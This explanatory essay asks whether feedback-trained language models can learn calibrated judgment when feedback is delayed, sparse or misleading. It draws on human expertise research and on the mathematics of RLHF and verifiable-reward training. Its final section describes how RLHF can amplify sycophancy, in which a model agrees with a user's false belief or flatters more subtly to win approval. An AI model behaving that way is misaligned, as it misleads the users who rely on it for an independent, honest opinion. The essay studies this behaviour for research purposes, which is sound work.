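# Can feedback-trained AI models acquire calibrated judgment where feedback is delayed, sparse or misleading?

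## What are kind and wicked learning environments, and how does feedback train a model?

In the psychology of judgment, a learning environment is the set of conditions under which a person makes estimates and finds out how they turned out. A weather forecaster gives a chance of rain and knows within a day whether it rained. A personnel manager turns down an applicant and never learns how they would have done in the job. Both can build up twenty years of experience, but the manager sees results only for the people he hired, so he lacks much of the information he needs to correct his mistakes. Psychologists use such differences to explain why long practice makes some people accurate but only makes others confident.

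Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also get much of their ability from feedback. In one kind of training, people compare answers, and the model shifts toward the answers people prefer. In another, a program checks the model's answers against known results. Users ask these models for forecasts, diagnoses and policy advice, where the correct answer often becomes known late, only in some cases, or never.

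### Hogarth's distinction

The psychologist Robin Hogarth introduced the terms "kind" and "wicked" for learning environments in his 2001 book *Educating Intuition*. In a kind environment, people get accurate and timely feedback, and their intuitions come to fit the task (Hogarth, 2002, *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*). In a wicked environment, feedback is missing or misleading, and people can learn to trust responses that are quite wrong.

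His standard example is a physician in a New York hospital in the early twentieth century. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story from the medical author Lewis Thomas. The physician was known for spotting typhoid fever in its early stages. He thought the tongue's appearance revealed the disease, so he felt patients' tongues with his fingers before predicting typhoid, and his predictions always came true. His hands were spreading the infection, and Thomas judged him "a more effective carrier, using only his hands, than Typhoid Mary", the New York cook who infected people without falling ill herself. The physician did well by ordinary standards, since his predictions were definite and the patients did have typhoid. To find his error, he would have needed to compare them with patients whose tongues nobody had touched.

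Hogarth and colleagues turned the distinction into a framework by separating two settings. In the learning setting, a person learns a relation, such as how well a test predicts job performance. In the target setting, the person applies it, for instance to this year's applicants. Experience carries over when the cases in the two settings match. They still class the environment as kind if the test predicts performance only roughly, as long as its misses are random. The environment is wicked when the mismatch is systematic. They concede that predictions can be worse in a very noisy kind environment than in a mildly wicked one, but the remedies differ because collecting more cases averages out random error but may not correct a skewed sample.

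Feedback can go wrong in at least seven ways, and real settings often combine several of them.

- It comes late. An emergency-room physician sees how a patient responds at once but not the long-term consequences, an example from Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*.
- It is sparse. A video-game player who misjudges a leap gets another try straight away, as Larrick and Feiler point out, whereas life often gives people one try at a big decision.
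- It is noisy. A good decision can turn out badly and a poor one well, so a handful of outcomes says little about the quality of the judgment behind them.
- It is selective. The manager sees how the people he hired perform and nothing about the ones he rejected. A related trouble arises for shop managers who sell out: they know demand exceeded their stock but not by how much, and Larrick and Feiler describe research in which people in this position came to underestimate demand even with training and a reward for accuracy.
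- The judge's own action alters it. The typhoid case is the extreme. In a milder one, a firm gives its chosen applicants excellent mentors, they do well, and the manager credits the selection test.
- Someone's approval takes its place. The judge then learns whether a listener liked the answer, which may have little to do with whether the answer was right.
- The world has changed since. Hogarth and colleagues imagine a local university that lowers its admission standards, so that the strongest candidates vanish from the applicant pool without the manager noticing.

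None of the cases Hogarth and colleagues describe involves approval. The nearest is a manager who rates applicants by their looks, which are unrelated to performance. Larrick and Feiler's example of an astrologer is closer. He can reason consistently and even eloquently about the stars, but his predictions are unrelated to events. If his audience pays for eloquence, he will stay in business without learning anything about the future.

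Hogarth and colleagues generally classify environments that change over time as wicked, but they allow that such environments can be kind if the pattern of change shows up during learning, as it does with the seasons.

People also have trouble noticing any of this. Hogarth and colleagues write that, by default, people expect what comes next to resemble what they have seen. Even someone who knows that part of the record is missing will struggle to correct for it, because the right correction depends on what the missing part contains.

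Good feedback improves judgment only if the task is also predictable, a condition Larrick and Feiler treat separately. Nobody gets better at calling fair coin tosses, even with immediate feedback. The same analyst can face both predictable and unpredictable tasks, since valuing a company's shares follows fairly simple rules but forecasting changes in their price is close to hopeless. Counting right and wrong answers would therefore mislead. The correct forecast for a fair coin toss is 50%, and a fair score has to give credit for it.

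### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Calibration is agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. When a calibrated forecaster calls events 70% likely, 70% of them happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A forecaster can have either without the other.

Researchers often summarise calibration in one number, the expected calibration error. To calculate it, they group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

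The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over cases, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who always says 50% scores 0.25, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Brier (1950) proposed the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a paper from the US Weather Bureau. Meteorologists had by then argued for half a century over how to grade forecasts. Brier complained that existing schemes tempted forecasters into "playing the system" by announcing whatever would grade well instead of what they expected, and he wanted a score that gave them no reason to do so.

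Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give the modern definition of what he was after. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who believes some probability can expect no better score than the one he gets by stating it. It is strictly proper if every other statement does worse. The proof for the Brier score is short. Let the forecaster believe the probability is $q$ and state $p$. His expected score is

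$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

He cannot control the last term, and the squared term is zero only when $p = q$, so he does best only by reporting his honest probability.

Many reasonable-looking scores fail this test. One is the distance between forecast and outcome, without the squaring. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a penalty of 0.42 if he says 70%, but only 0.30 if he says 100%. Someone who learned from this score would learn to exaggerate.

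The logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also strictly proper. A forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty. Waghmare and Ziegel caution that proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with endless data.

Suppose two forecasters assess the same 100 cases, of which 30 turn out to be events. The first says 30% every time. His forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help anyone tell the cases apart. His Brier score is 0.21. The second says 80% for 25 cases, of which 20 are events, and 13.3% for the other 75, of which 10 are events. She is also calibrated, and her Brier score is better, at about 0.127. The expected calibration error is zero for both, so it doesn't capture the difference between them.

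The whole of her advantage comes from separating the cases, which becomes visible when the score is split into parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{calibration gap} - \text{separation} + \bar{o}(1-\bar{o}).$$

The overall share of events, $\bar{o}$, is 0.3, so the last term is 0.21 for every forecaster who faces these cases. The calibration gap is the average squared distance between the probability a forecaster gives and how often the event happens when they give it. Separation is the average squared distance between those frequencies and the overall share. The table adds a forecaster with the opposite fault, who says 60% before every event and 50% before every non-event.

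| Forecasts | Calibration gap | Separation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% for every case | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
| 80% for 25 cases, 13.3% for 75 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.127 |
| 60% for every event, 50% for every non-event | 0.223 | 0.210 | 0.223 |

The forecaster in the bottom row discriminates perfectly but still scores worse than the one who always says 30%. His forecasts are easy to correct, because anyone who studied his record could read his 60% as "yes" and his 50% as "no" and never be wrong. Relabelling can't fix the constant forecast, which contains no information about individual cases.

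Brier gave an example of ten rain forecasts, in which it rained on three of the ten days. A constant forecast of 30% scored 0.42 on his original scale, which counts rain and no-rain separately and so doubles the figures above. The actual forecasts did better, scoring 0.19. In a longer series of 85 forecasts, he found that the stated probabilities rose with the observed frequencies but did not match them, and he advised the forecaster to adjust his probability scale. He added that a good match alone would not make forecasts useful, because a forecaster also has to give probabilities closer to 0% and 100%.

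Judgment therefore requires more than calibration. It means making estimates on new cases that track the truth, carry confidence matched to their accuracy, and do not shift toward what the listener wants to hear. A Brier score on new cases measures the first two together, if the outcomes are known. The third needs a separate test, such as asking the model the same question twice, with the user stating one opinion the first time and the opposite opinion the second. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with a user's stated or implied view even though that view is wrong.

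### How feedback trains a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training adjusts the parameters, and the stages of training differ mainly in where the signal for the adjustment comes from.

Pretraining comes first and uses the most text. The model reads a huge collection of documents and, at each position, assigns probabilities to the next token. The training program then changes the model's parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. The penalty at every token is the logarithmic score, which is a strictly proper scoring rule. This is about as kind as a learning environment can be, because the feedback is instant, error-free and plentiful. But the feedback concerns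 what people wrote, so where most documents repeat a mistake, a calibrated prediction of the next word will repeat it too.

A pretrained model continues text and does not yet answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the training stages that follow pretraining, gives an example from Meta's pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the rights of plant breeders.

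Preference-based training, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), helps turn such a model into an assistant. Lambert sets out three steps.

1. The developers train the model to follow instructions, usually on example conversations.
2. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. From these choices the developers train a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and gives a number for how much people would like it.
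3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Asking people to rate every answer would cost too much, according to the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), so a reward model, which models their preferences, does most of the rating. Developers can update the reward model from time to time with new comparisons of the improved AI model's answers.

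The usual way to fit a reward model is the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of being preferred:

$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \sigma\big(R(x,y) - R(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ are the two answers, and $R$ is the reward model's score. If one answer scores a point more than the other, the formula gives it a 73% chance of being preferred. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability given to the rater's choice. This is the logarithmic score again, so it rewards probabilities that match how often raters choose each answer. The truth of an answer affects training only as far as it affects what raters choose.

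In the last step the language model does not chase the reward without restraint. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey of these methods, gives an objective with two main parts:

$$\text{maximise} \quad \mathbb{E}\,[R(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The expectation is the average reward over the model's own answers. The KL term measures how far the model being trained, $\pi$, has drifted from its starting version, $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that drift is penalized. The reward model is only a proxy for human preference, fitted to a limited set of comparisons, so the penalty keeps the language model near the kind of text on which there is some reason to expect the reward model to be accurate.

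Outcome-based training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on a family of open models and their training. The developers kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a checking function. When the model attempts a mathematics problem, a program compares its final answer with the known one and rewards the model only if they match. Instructions with testable constraints can also be used, because a program can check whether an answer obeys them.

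Many developers run this stage with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to one question, and the algorithm grades each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's own reward, then usually dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and two of eight answers are right. The average reward is 0.25, so the right answers get a grade of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58, and training makes the right ones more likely. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every grade is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

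The checker rewards correctness instead of approval, which removes one of the seven faults, but others can remain. A mathematics problem comes with a known answer, but a forecast of next year's election can't be checked until after the vote, and nobody can observe the outcome of a treatment that a patient did not receive. The basic checker also scores only the answer, so a model that adds "I am 95% sure" earns the same reward for the same answer as one that adds "I am guessing", unless the developers include a scoring rule for confidence in the reward.

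Wheeler and Jeunen (2025), in *Procedural Memory Is Not All You Need*, apply Hogarth's distinction to language models and conclude that the models do well in kind environments but have no way to cope with wicked ones. They blame the architecture, which they compare to procedural memory, the kind of memory used to play the piano. A model's parameters stay fixed while people use it, and it keeps nothing from one session to the next unless someone puts it back into the prompt. Further training on new data is expensive and can damage old skills. Their example is a shopping assistant whose user leaves abruptly after seeing its recommendations. The user may be displeased, distracted or undecided, and the model cannot determine which. Wheeler and Jeunen propose moving the learning to a separate module that tracks each user over time and maintains several possible explanations.

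Memory of this kind would surely help the shopping assistant, but the lack of it is doubtful as a general explanation. The typhoid physician remembered his cases and still drew the wrong lesson, because what he got to see was misleading. A shopper's departure is also ambiguous to any observer, so a separate module would have to guess at its meaning too. Fixed parameters also matter less if a model can form its judgment beforehand, from past cases with known outcomes, and then apply it to new ones. Wheeler and Jeunen's position implies that this will not work in wicked settings whatever the training signal, so a language model that learned from resolved questions and then forecast new events well would be evidence against their position.

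## When do people learn good judgment from experience?

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein worked together for several years on the question of when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Klein had spent much of his career studying experts who make good decisions quickly, while Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which people's intuitions were wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they report that they had expected to disagree on many issues but found that they mostly agreed.

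### Two traditions and two conditions

Klein's tradition, naturalistic decision making, began with research on chess masters. By one estimate, they recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which lets them see a good move without working through the alternatives. Klein and his colleagues later studied firefighting commanders and found that a commander usually thought of only one option, rather than comparing two as they had expected. He imagined carrying it out, and changed or dropped it if he foresaw a problem. Other researchers studied nurses in newborn intensive care units, who could spot life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive but at first could not explain how. The researchers identified the signs the nurses were using by going through particular incidents with them. Some of these signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite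 of the signs of infection in adults.

Kahneman's tradition is called heuristics and biases, after the mental shortcuts it studies and the errors they cause. It goes back to a 1954 book in which the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared the forecasts of human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had. Kahneman read the book while he was assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. After an interview and some field tests, he felt that he knew each candidate and could predict how well the candidate would do in combat. Figures from the officer school showed that the assessments predicted next to nothing, but he still felt that he understood each new candidate, and he called this feeling the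 illusion of validity.

The two groups also judged expertise by different standards. Klein's colleagues usually identify experts by asking people in the field who is best, so they define an expert as someone who outperforms other practitioners. Kahneman's colleagues prefer to compare a professional with the best formula anyone can build from the same information. An experienced clinician can outperform novices and still do worse than the formula.

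Kahneman and Klein found common ground in a definition from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, who held that intuition is simply recognition. A cue in the situation calls up information from memory, and that information supplies the answer. For this to work, the environment must contain cues that are reliably related to what the person is judging, and the person must be able to learn them through long practice with rapid, clear feedback. Kahneman and Klein call an environment with reliable cues "high-validity". There are probably signs before a burning building collapses, for example, so an experienced commander can learn to sense the danger. An environment can be high-validity even when outcomes are uncertain. In poker, a skilled player can learn which bets are favourable, even though many of them lose.

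They still differed over the cases in between. In a later interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Klein said that big corporate decisions have enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions, provided they then examine them. Kahneman was warier of intuition unless the expert had dealt with the same kind of problem many times, as surgeons have. They also disagreed about checklists. Klein favoured them for repetitive tasks in predictable settings, while Kahneman thought they were needed most where predictability is low, because they may restrain overconfidence.

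### Why feeling sure is a poor guide

According to Kahneman and Klein, correct and mistaken intuitions feel the same to the person who has them. People who lack skill at a task still draw an answer from memory, often by replacing the question with an easier one. For example, when people guess the university grades of a student who read fluently at age four, they tend to name grades as impressive as the early reading, although early reading only weakly predicts grades. Confidence often depends on how consistent the available information is, so several weak pieces of evidence that repeat one another can make someone very sure.

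Plous's *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes a 1965 experiment that shows this happening. The psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 people, some clinical psychologists and the rest students, a four-part case history of a troubled young man. After each part, they answered the same multiple-choice questions about him and said how likely they were to be right. After the first part, they got 26% right, when guessing would have given 20%, and their average confidence was 33%. As they read on, their confidence rose but their accuracy did not improve significantly. By the end, more than 90% of them were overconfident.

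People remained overconfident even when they were offered bets on their answers. In experiments that Plous reviews, when people put the odds that they were right at 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time. The experimenters then offered bets on answers that people had rated at 50 to 1 or better. Thirteen of 19 people accepted, and all of them would have lost money if the experimenters had collected.

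Some professionals seem to know their limits. Kahneman and Klein mention weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists, who typically decline to give judgments outside their area. These people work with standard methods and clear feedback, and they suffer directly when they are wrong. Good feedback may therefore teach people when to withhold a judgment as well as how to make one. But outsiders can't tell from an expert's confidence whether he knows his limits, so Kahneman and Klein advise them to ask how predictable the task is and what chance the expert has had to learn it.

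### Which professions learn

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, traced the dispute to the professions each side studied. Decision researchers had looked mainly at experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists. Cognitive scientists had looked at experts in fields like physics, where the subject matter stays the same. Both sets of findings could therefore be correct for the experts studied.

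His review found real expertise in groups including livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and insurance analysts. Experienced stockbrokers, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts did poorly. The successful groups tend to have more predictable outcomes, get better feedback and judge things that don't change. Because these features occur together, comparing professions can't show how much each one matters.

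Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both lists. An auditor can be expert with hard figures such as unpaid invoices and much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule. It also helps explain overconfidence. An intelligence analyst may get plenty of feedback that supports his short-term judgments and then feel confident about his long-term ones too, even though feedback on those is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". So it makes more sense to ask whether someone could have learned a particular task than whether their profession has experts.

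The psychologist Berndt Brehmer was more pessimistic in *In one word: Not from experience* (1980). Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, summarise his comparison between learning from experience and learning in a laboratory or classroom. A student knows there is something to learn, knows what it is, and can find out whether he has learned it. In ordinary life a person may have none of these advantages, and noisy outcomes make learning even harder.

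Formulas handle this kind of noise better than people do. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared human judgment with mechanical prediction. The mechanical method was more accurate in 63 studies and the human judges in eight, with no difference in the other 65. Statistical analysis is better at finding weak cues, and a formula weighs them the same way every time. In an earlier experiment, Lewis Goldberg fitted a separate formula to each of 29 clinicians' diagnoses from personality tests. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The clinicians evidently had useful rules but lost accuracy by applying them inconsistently.

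### Selective feedback in numbers

None of this helps when the record is misleading. In 1978, Einhorn and Hogarth published a model of how people can become confident in a judgment that has little or no validity. Their 1981 review explains the model's components, including the personnel manager's problem of selective feedback.

Suppose a selector with no skill accepts 20 of 100 candidates from a pool in which 60% would succeed. He can expect to see 12 successes. Of the 80 he rejected, 48 would also have succeeded, but he never hears of them. Now suppose that acceptance raises the chance of success to 80%, perhaps because the organisation trains its recruits well. He sees 16 of his 20 succeed and credits his own judgment. The table compares him with a skilled selector in an organisation whose training has no effect. For rejected candidates, it shows how they would do without the training.

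| Selector | Accepted: succeed / fail | Rejected: succeed / fail |
|---|---|---|
| No skill, acceptance has no effect | 12 / 8 | 48 / 32 |
| No skill, acceptance raises success to 80% | 16 / 4 | 48 / 32 |
| Real skill, acceptance has no effect | 16 / 4 | 44 / 36 |

The two selectors with 16 successes have identical records. If the unskilled one followed up the people he rejected, he would find that 60% of them had done well elsewhere, against 80% of the people he accepted, and he would wrongly take this as proof of his skill. To find out whether he has any skill, he has to accept some candidates he would normally turn down. If he did, 80% of those would succeed too, compared with 55% if the skilled selector in the bottom row did the same.

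Success rates also depend on how many candidates are suitable and how many the selector must take. In a pool where 90% would succeed, a selector with no skill can expect 18 successes out of 20. A perfect judge who has to fill 80 places from the original pool will accept all 60 suitable people and 20 unsuitable ones, for a success rate of 75%. That is lower than the rate of the unskilled selector whose organisation trains its recruits. Luck can also make an unskilled selector look skilled. If acceptance doesn't affect how candidates perform and each independently has a 60% chance of success, about one unskilled selector in 20 will see 16 or more successes out of 20. Kahneman and Klein expect such lucky people to become overconfident, and they think the financial industry provides many examples.

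Einhorn and Hogarth give the example of a waiter in a busy restaurant who thinks he can tell which customers will tip well. He gives those customers better service, they tip more, and his prediction comes true. He could test his judgment by giving poor service to some customers he expects to be generous and good service to some of the others. But if his judgment is sound, the experiment will cost him tips, and Einhorn and Hogarth doubt that a waiter who understood the problem would necessarily run it.

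### Weather forecasters and physicians

Weather forecasters have none of the waiter's difficulties, because their forecasts don't affect the rain and they find out whether it rained no matter what they predicted. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler studied forecasters' record in the 1970s. Larrick and Feiler report that when the forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time.

The usual contrast is with physicians at an outpatient clinic treating patients with possible pneumonia. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (1981, reprinted in 2009), found that they overestimated the probability of the disease. Of the patients to whom physicians gave a 90% chance of pneumonia, only about 15% had it, according to the popular book *Risk Intelligence*, as quoted in the Behavioral Scientist's *Who's more accurate*.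 An estimate of 90% for those patients gives an average Brier score of 0.69, while an estimate of 15% would have given 0.13.

The physicians had some ability to discriminate between patients. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead found that they were sensitive to how informative different symptoms were and seemed to correctly use information about how common the disease was. But they were poorly calibrated, and someone with their records could have improved the estimates by scaling them down.

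Differences in feedback may not explain the whole gap. A forecaster's job is to state a probability, whereas a physician has to decide what to do and has a reason to lean towards suspecting pneumonia, since missing it can be much worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. But other evidence supports the role of feedback. Plous notes that expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers, who also regularly learn how their judgments turned out, show little or no overconfidence.

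Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) tested the idea more directly in *Training for calibration* by giving people feedback on their probability estimates. The participants' calibration improved, and a shorter course of three sessions produced the same pattern. But the improvement carried over only modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants had used probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before training. People can apparently learn calibration quickly, but they may learn it for one kind of question at a time.

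### Political experts and forecasting tournaments

Political forecasting seems to lack both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed experts' long-term forecasts of political and economic events for about 15 years and published the results in 2005. According to Kahneman and Klein, these highly educated and experienced experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at forecasting political events. Larrick and Feiler describe political pundits as marginally better than novices.

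Kahneman and Klein attribute political experts' poor results to the environment, and even call the task impossible. Their example is that the twentieth century would surely have been different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but nobody can say how. If they are right, better feedback would not have helped, because there was nothing to learn. But Larrick and Feiler point out that political experts also work with feedback that is late and open to interpretation, so the poor results don't show which condition caused them.

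Tetlock later studied forecasting with better feedback, in a tournament on world events that IARPA, a research agency serving US intelligence, ran from 2011 to 2015. The questions had precise wording and deadlines, mostly within a year, and the organisers graded forecasts with Brier scores. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the competing groups, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. They randomly assigned some to a short course in probability, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. They also assigned some to work in teams and others alone. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues reported in 2014 that both training and teamwork improved calibration and discrimination. The project put the top 2% of forecasters from the first year, whom it called superforecasters, into separate teams,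 which did better still.

These results are evidence that some political events can be forecast a few months ahead, because otherwise a course in probability would not have improved discrimination. The results don't contradict Kahneman and Klein about the long term, because the tournament avoided long-term questions. Its organisers made a wicked setting kinder largely by choosing which questions to ask. This method can't provide a scored forecast of whether an alliance will last 30 years, but it can provide scored forecasts of nearer events that bear on that question.

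These comparisons also make it hard to tell how much of the gain came from feedback, because every forecaster was scored. The random assignment therefore measured only what training and teams added to scoring. The training taught methods that other people had already worked out. The superforecaster teams owed part of their success to selection, which finds good judges without necessarily making anyone better. But that selection required scores, which nobody keeps for ordinary political commentary.

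Larrick and Feiler describe other ways to make up for a poor learning environment. Medical students don't have to discover treatments by trial and error, because they start from what thousands of earlier studies found. Pilots practise emergencies they may never face in simulators, where mistakes are harmless. But a whole profession can also pass on an error, as when doctors accepted bloodletting for centuries. Controlled experiments speed up collective learning because they test beliefs on purpose, as the waiter would if he were willing to risk his tips.

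### What carries over to language models

A language model starts with much of this shared knowledge from training on textbooks, and it can be trained on many more cases than a person sees in a career. This could help where cues are weak, since formulas outperformed clinicians by finding faint regularities and using them consistently. But a language model is less consistent than a formula, because it may give different probabilities when asked the same question twice. Averaging several of its answers partly corrects for this.

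A model can also practice forecasting past events, which people can't do once they know the outcome. A developer can take a model whose training text stops before an election, ask it for the probability that a candidate will win, and score the answer at once. This removes the delay, but only for events that have already been resolved.

More cases don't correct a biased signal. Suppose an employer trains a model on 20,000 accepted candidates instead of 20, in the organisation where acceptance raises success to 80%. The standard error of the observed success rate shrinks from about 9 percentage points to 0.3. But the records still don't show how the rejected candidates would have done with the same training, so the employer can't tell from them whether the selector had any skill. The model will learn the misleading figure more precisely than any human selector could. Similarly, if raters reward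 a confident tone, a model will learn that tone more thoroughly from a million ratings than from a thousand.

Wheeler and Jeunen argue that language models cannot cope with wicked environments at all, but they report no experiments. They cite the models' lack of memory, and they also argue that because language models are human intuition in the form of text, they share the weakness Hogarth found in human intuition in wicked environments. The research on people gives two reasons to doubt this second argument. First, intuition goes wrong when people form it from misleading feedback, but the tournament volunteers improved at political forecasting after learning methods that others had developed. Second, a model trained on many scored cases has something in common with Meehl's formulas, which outperformed human intuition in settings where intuition was weak.

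Wheeler and Jeunen's category of wicked environments is also too broad. It includes healthcare diagnostics, but Kahneman and Klein consider medicine fairly high in validity, and physicians appear on both of Shanteau's lists. Wheeler and Jeunen also describe kind and wicked as the ends of a continuum, which fits badly with a single verdict on all wicked environments. Late, missing and misleading outcomes call for different remedies, and a developer can supply some of these remedies during training.

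The separate learning module that Wheeler and Jeunen propose does contain a remedy for selective feedback. It uses Thompson sampling, which chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far. The module therefore keeps trying options that currently look inferior, which is the experiment the waiter was reluctant to run. The benefit comes from the experimenting, and a developer could train a language model on the results. Wheeler and Jeunen's claim is stronger for a model that nobody retrains, since customers' tastes may change after the model goes into use.

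## Does training on human approval teach judgment or teach pleasing the judge?

People who compare a language model's answers usually choose between them within minutes, before anyone has acted on the advice. This feedback is good in that it is immediate and developers can collect as much of it as they can pay for. But it measures how good an answer looks to someone who doesn't yet know how the advice will turn out. A shopper who hears that a cheap television has every feature she wants will rate the adviser highly, and she has no reason to change her mind until the television arrives.

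Immediate ratings work well when the rater can check the answer, for example against the answer key to a mathematics problem. When checking takes more time or knowledge than the rater has, the ratings depend partly on whether an answer is right and partly on whether it appeals to the rater. The language model can then raise its score by improving either correctness or appeal. Which one improves depends on the raters' habits, the answers the model already tends to give, and how hard the developers train it.

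### How training multiplies a small preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out this dependence for prompts in which the user holds a false belief. They start from the usual RLHF objective, which favours high-scoring answers and penalises drift from the starting model. If we ignore the limits of a real network, the objective has an exact solution for each prompt:

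$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ gives the probability of each answer before training and $r$ is the reward. Dividing by $Z$, the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the base model's answers, makes the probabilities add up to one. Here $\beta$ measures how strongly training pushes towards reward, so it is the inverse of the penalty written as $\beta$ earlier. In this idealised account, training makes each existing answer more or less common according to its reward, but creates no new answers.

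Suppose the base model agrees with a user's false belief in 30% of its answers and corrects it in the other 70%. The reward model gives 1 point for agreeing and 0.5 for correcting. With $\beta = 2$, each agreeing answer gets a weight of $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and each correcting answer a weight of $e^1 \approx 2.72$, so the new rate of agreement is

$$\frac{0.30 \times 7.39}{0.30 \times 7.39 + 0.70 \times 2.72} \approx 0.54.$$

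If the base model is confident about the facts and agrees only 1% of the time, the same training raises agreement to about 2.7%.

The first theorem in the paper covers any trait an answer might have. Let $g$ be 1 for answers that agree with the false belief and 0 for the rest. Training changes the average of $g$ by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(g,\, e^{\beta r}\big),$$

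where the covariance runs over the base model's own answers. A trait therefore spreads exactly when the answers that have it tend to carry larger weights. For a trait that is either present or absent, the covariance equals $p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)$, where $p$ is the base rate of agreement and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. In the example this gives $0.21 \times 4.67 / 4.12 \approx 0.24$, which is the rise from 30% to 54%.

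If training is moderate, a base model's confidence in the facts effectively eliminates the problem, as Shapira and colleagues conclude, because the factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the model is sure. Stronger training can override that confidence. In both versions of the example, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.7. With the same rewards and $\beta = 10$, it would multiply them by 148, and the model that agreed 1% of the time before training would agree 60% of the time afterward. The factor is largest when the base model is undecided, so a preference for agreement does the most damage on uncertain questions, such as forecasts, where a user has the most reason to want an independent opinion.

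More training can reverse an earlier rise in agreement, because the exponential gives great weight to rare answers with very high rewards. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95% of correcting answers score 0 and the other 5% are so well written that they score 3. Starting from 30% agreement, training with $\beta = 1$ raises it to 37%, but training with $\beta = 2$ lowers it to 13%, because the few excellent corrections then receive most of the weight. A few flattering answers with very high scores could instead raise agreement.

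### How the raters' bias becomes the reward

A reward model gets its scores from human comparisons, so any bias has to enter there. Comparing two agreeing answers can't reveal whether raters favour agreement. Only what Shapira and colleagues call mixed pairs can do that, where one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. If raters choose the agreeing answer $y_1$ over the correcting answer $y_0$ with probability $P$, the Bradley–Terry formula explains this by a score difference of $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$. The mixed-pair bias is the average of that difference:

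$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right].$$

With unlimited data and raters whose choices fit the formula, the average reward for agreeing exceeds the average reward for correcting by exactly the bias, $B(x)$. When the choices fit less well, agreeing still gets the higher average reward if the bias is large enough compared with the fitting error.

The half-point gap in the example means that raters choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time. Even this fairly mild preference is enough to raise agreement from 30% to 54%.

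Counting which kind of answer wins more often can mislead, though. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are mild and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is absurdly flattering and wins only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs, but agreeing answers have a slightly lower average score than corrections, because under the formula a 1% win rate corresponds to a very low score. Very light training would therefore reduce agreement. With $\beta = 2$, however, agreement would rise from 30% to about 46%, because training would nearly eliminate the absurd answers and make the mild ones more common. Raters who punish only blatant flattery would thus get a model that flatters more subtly.

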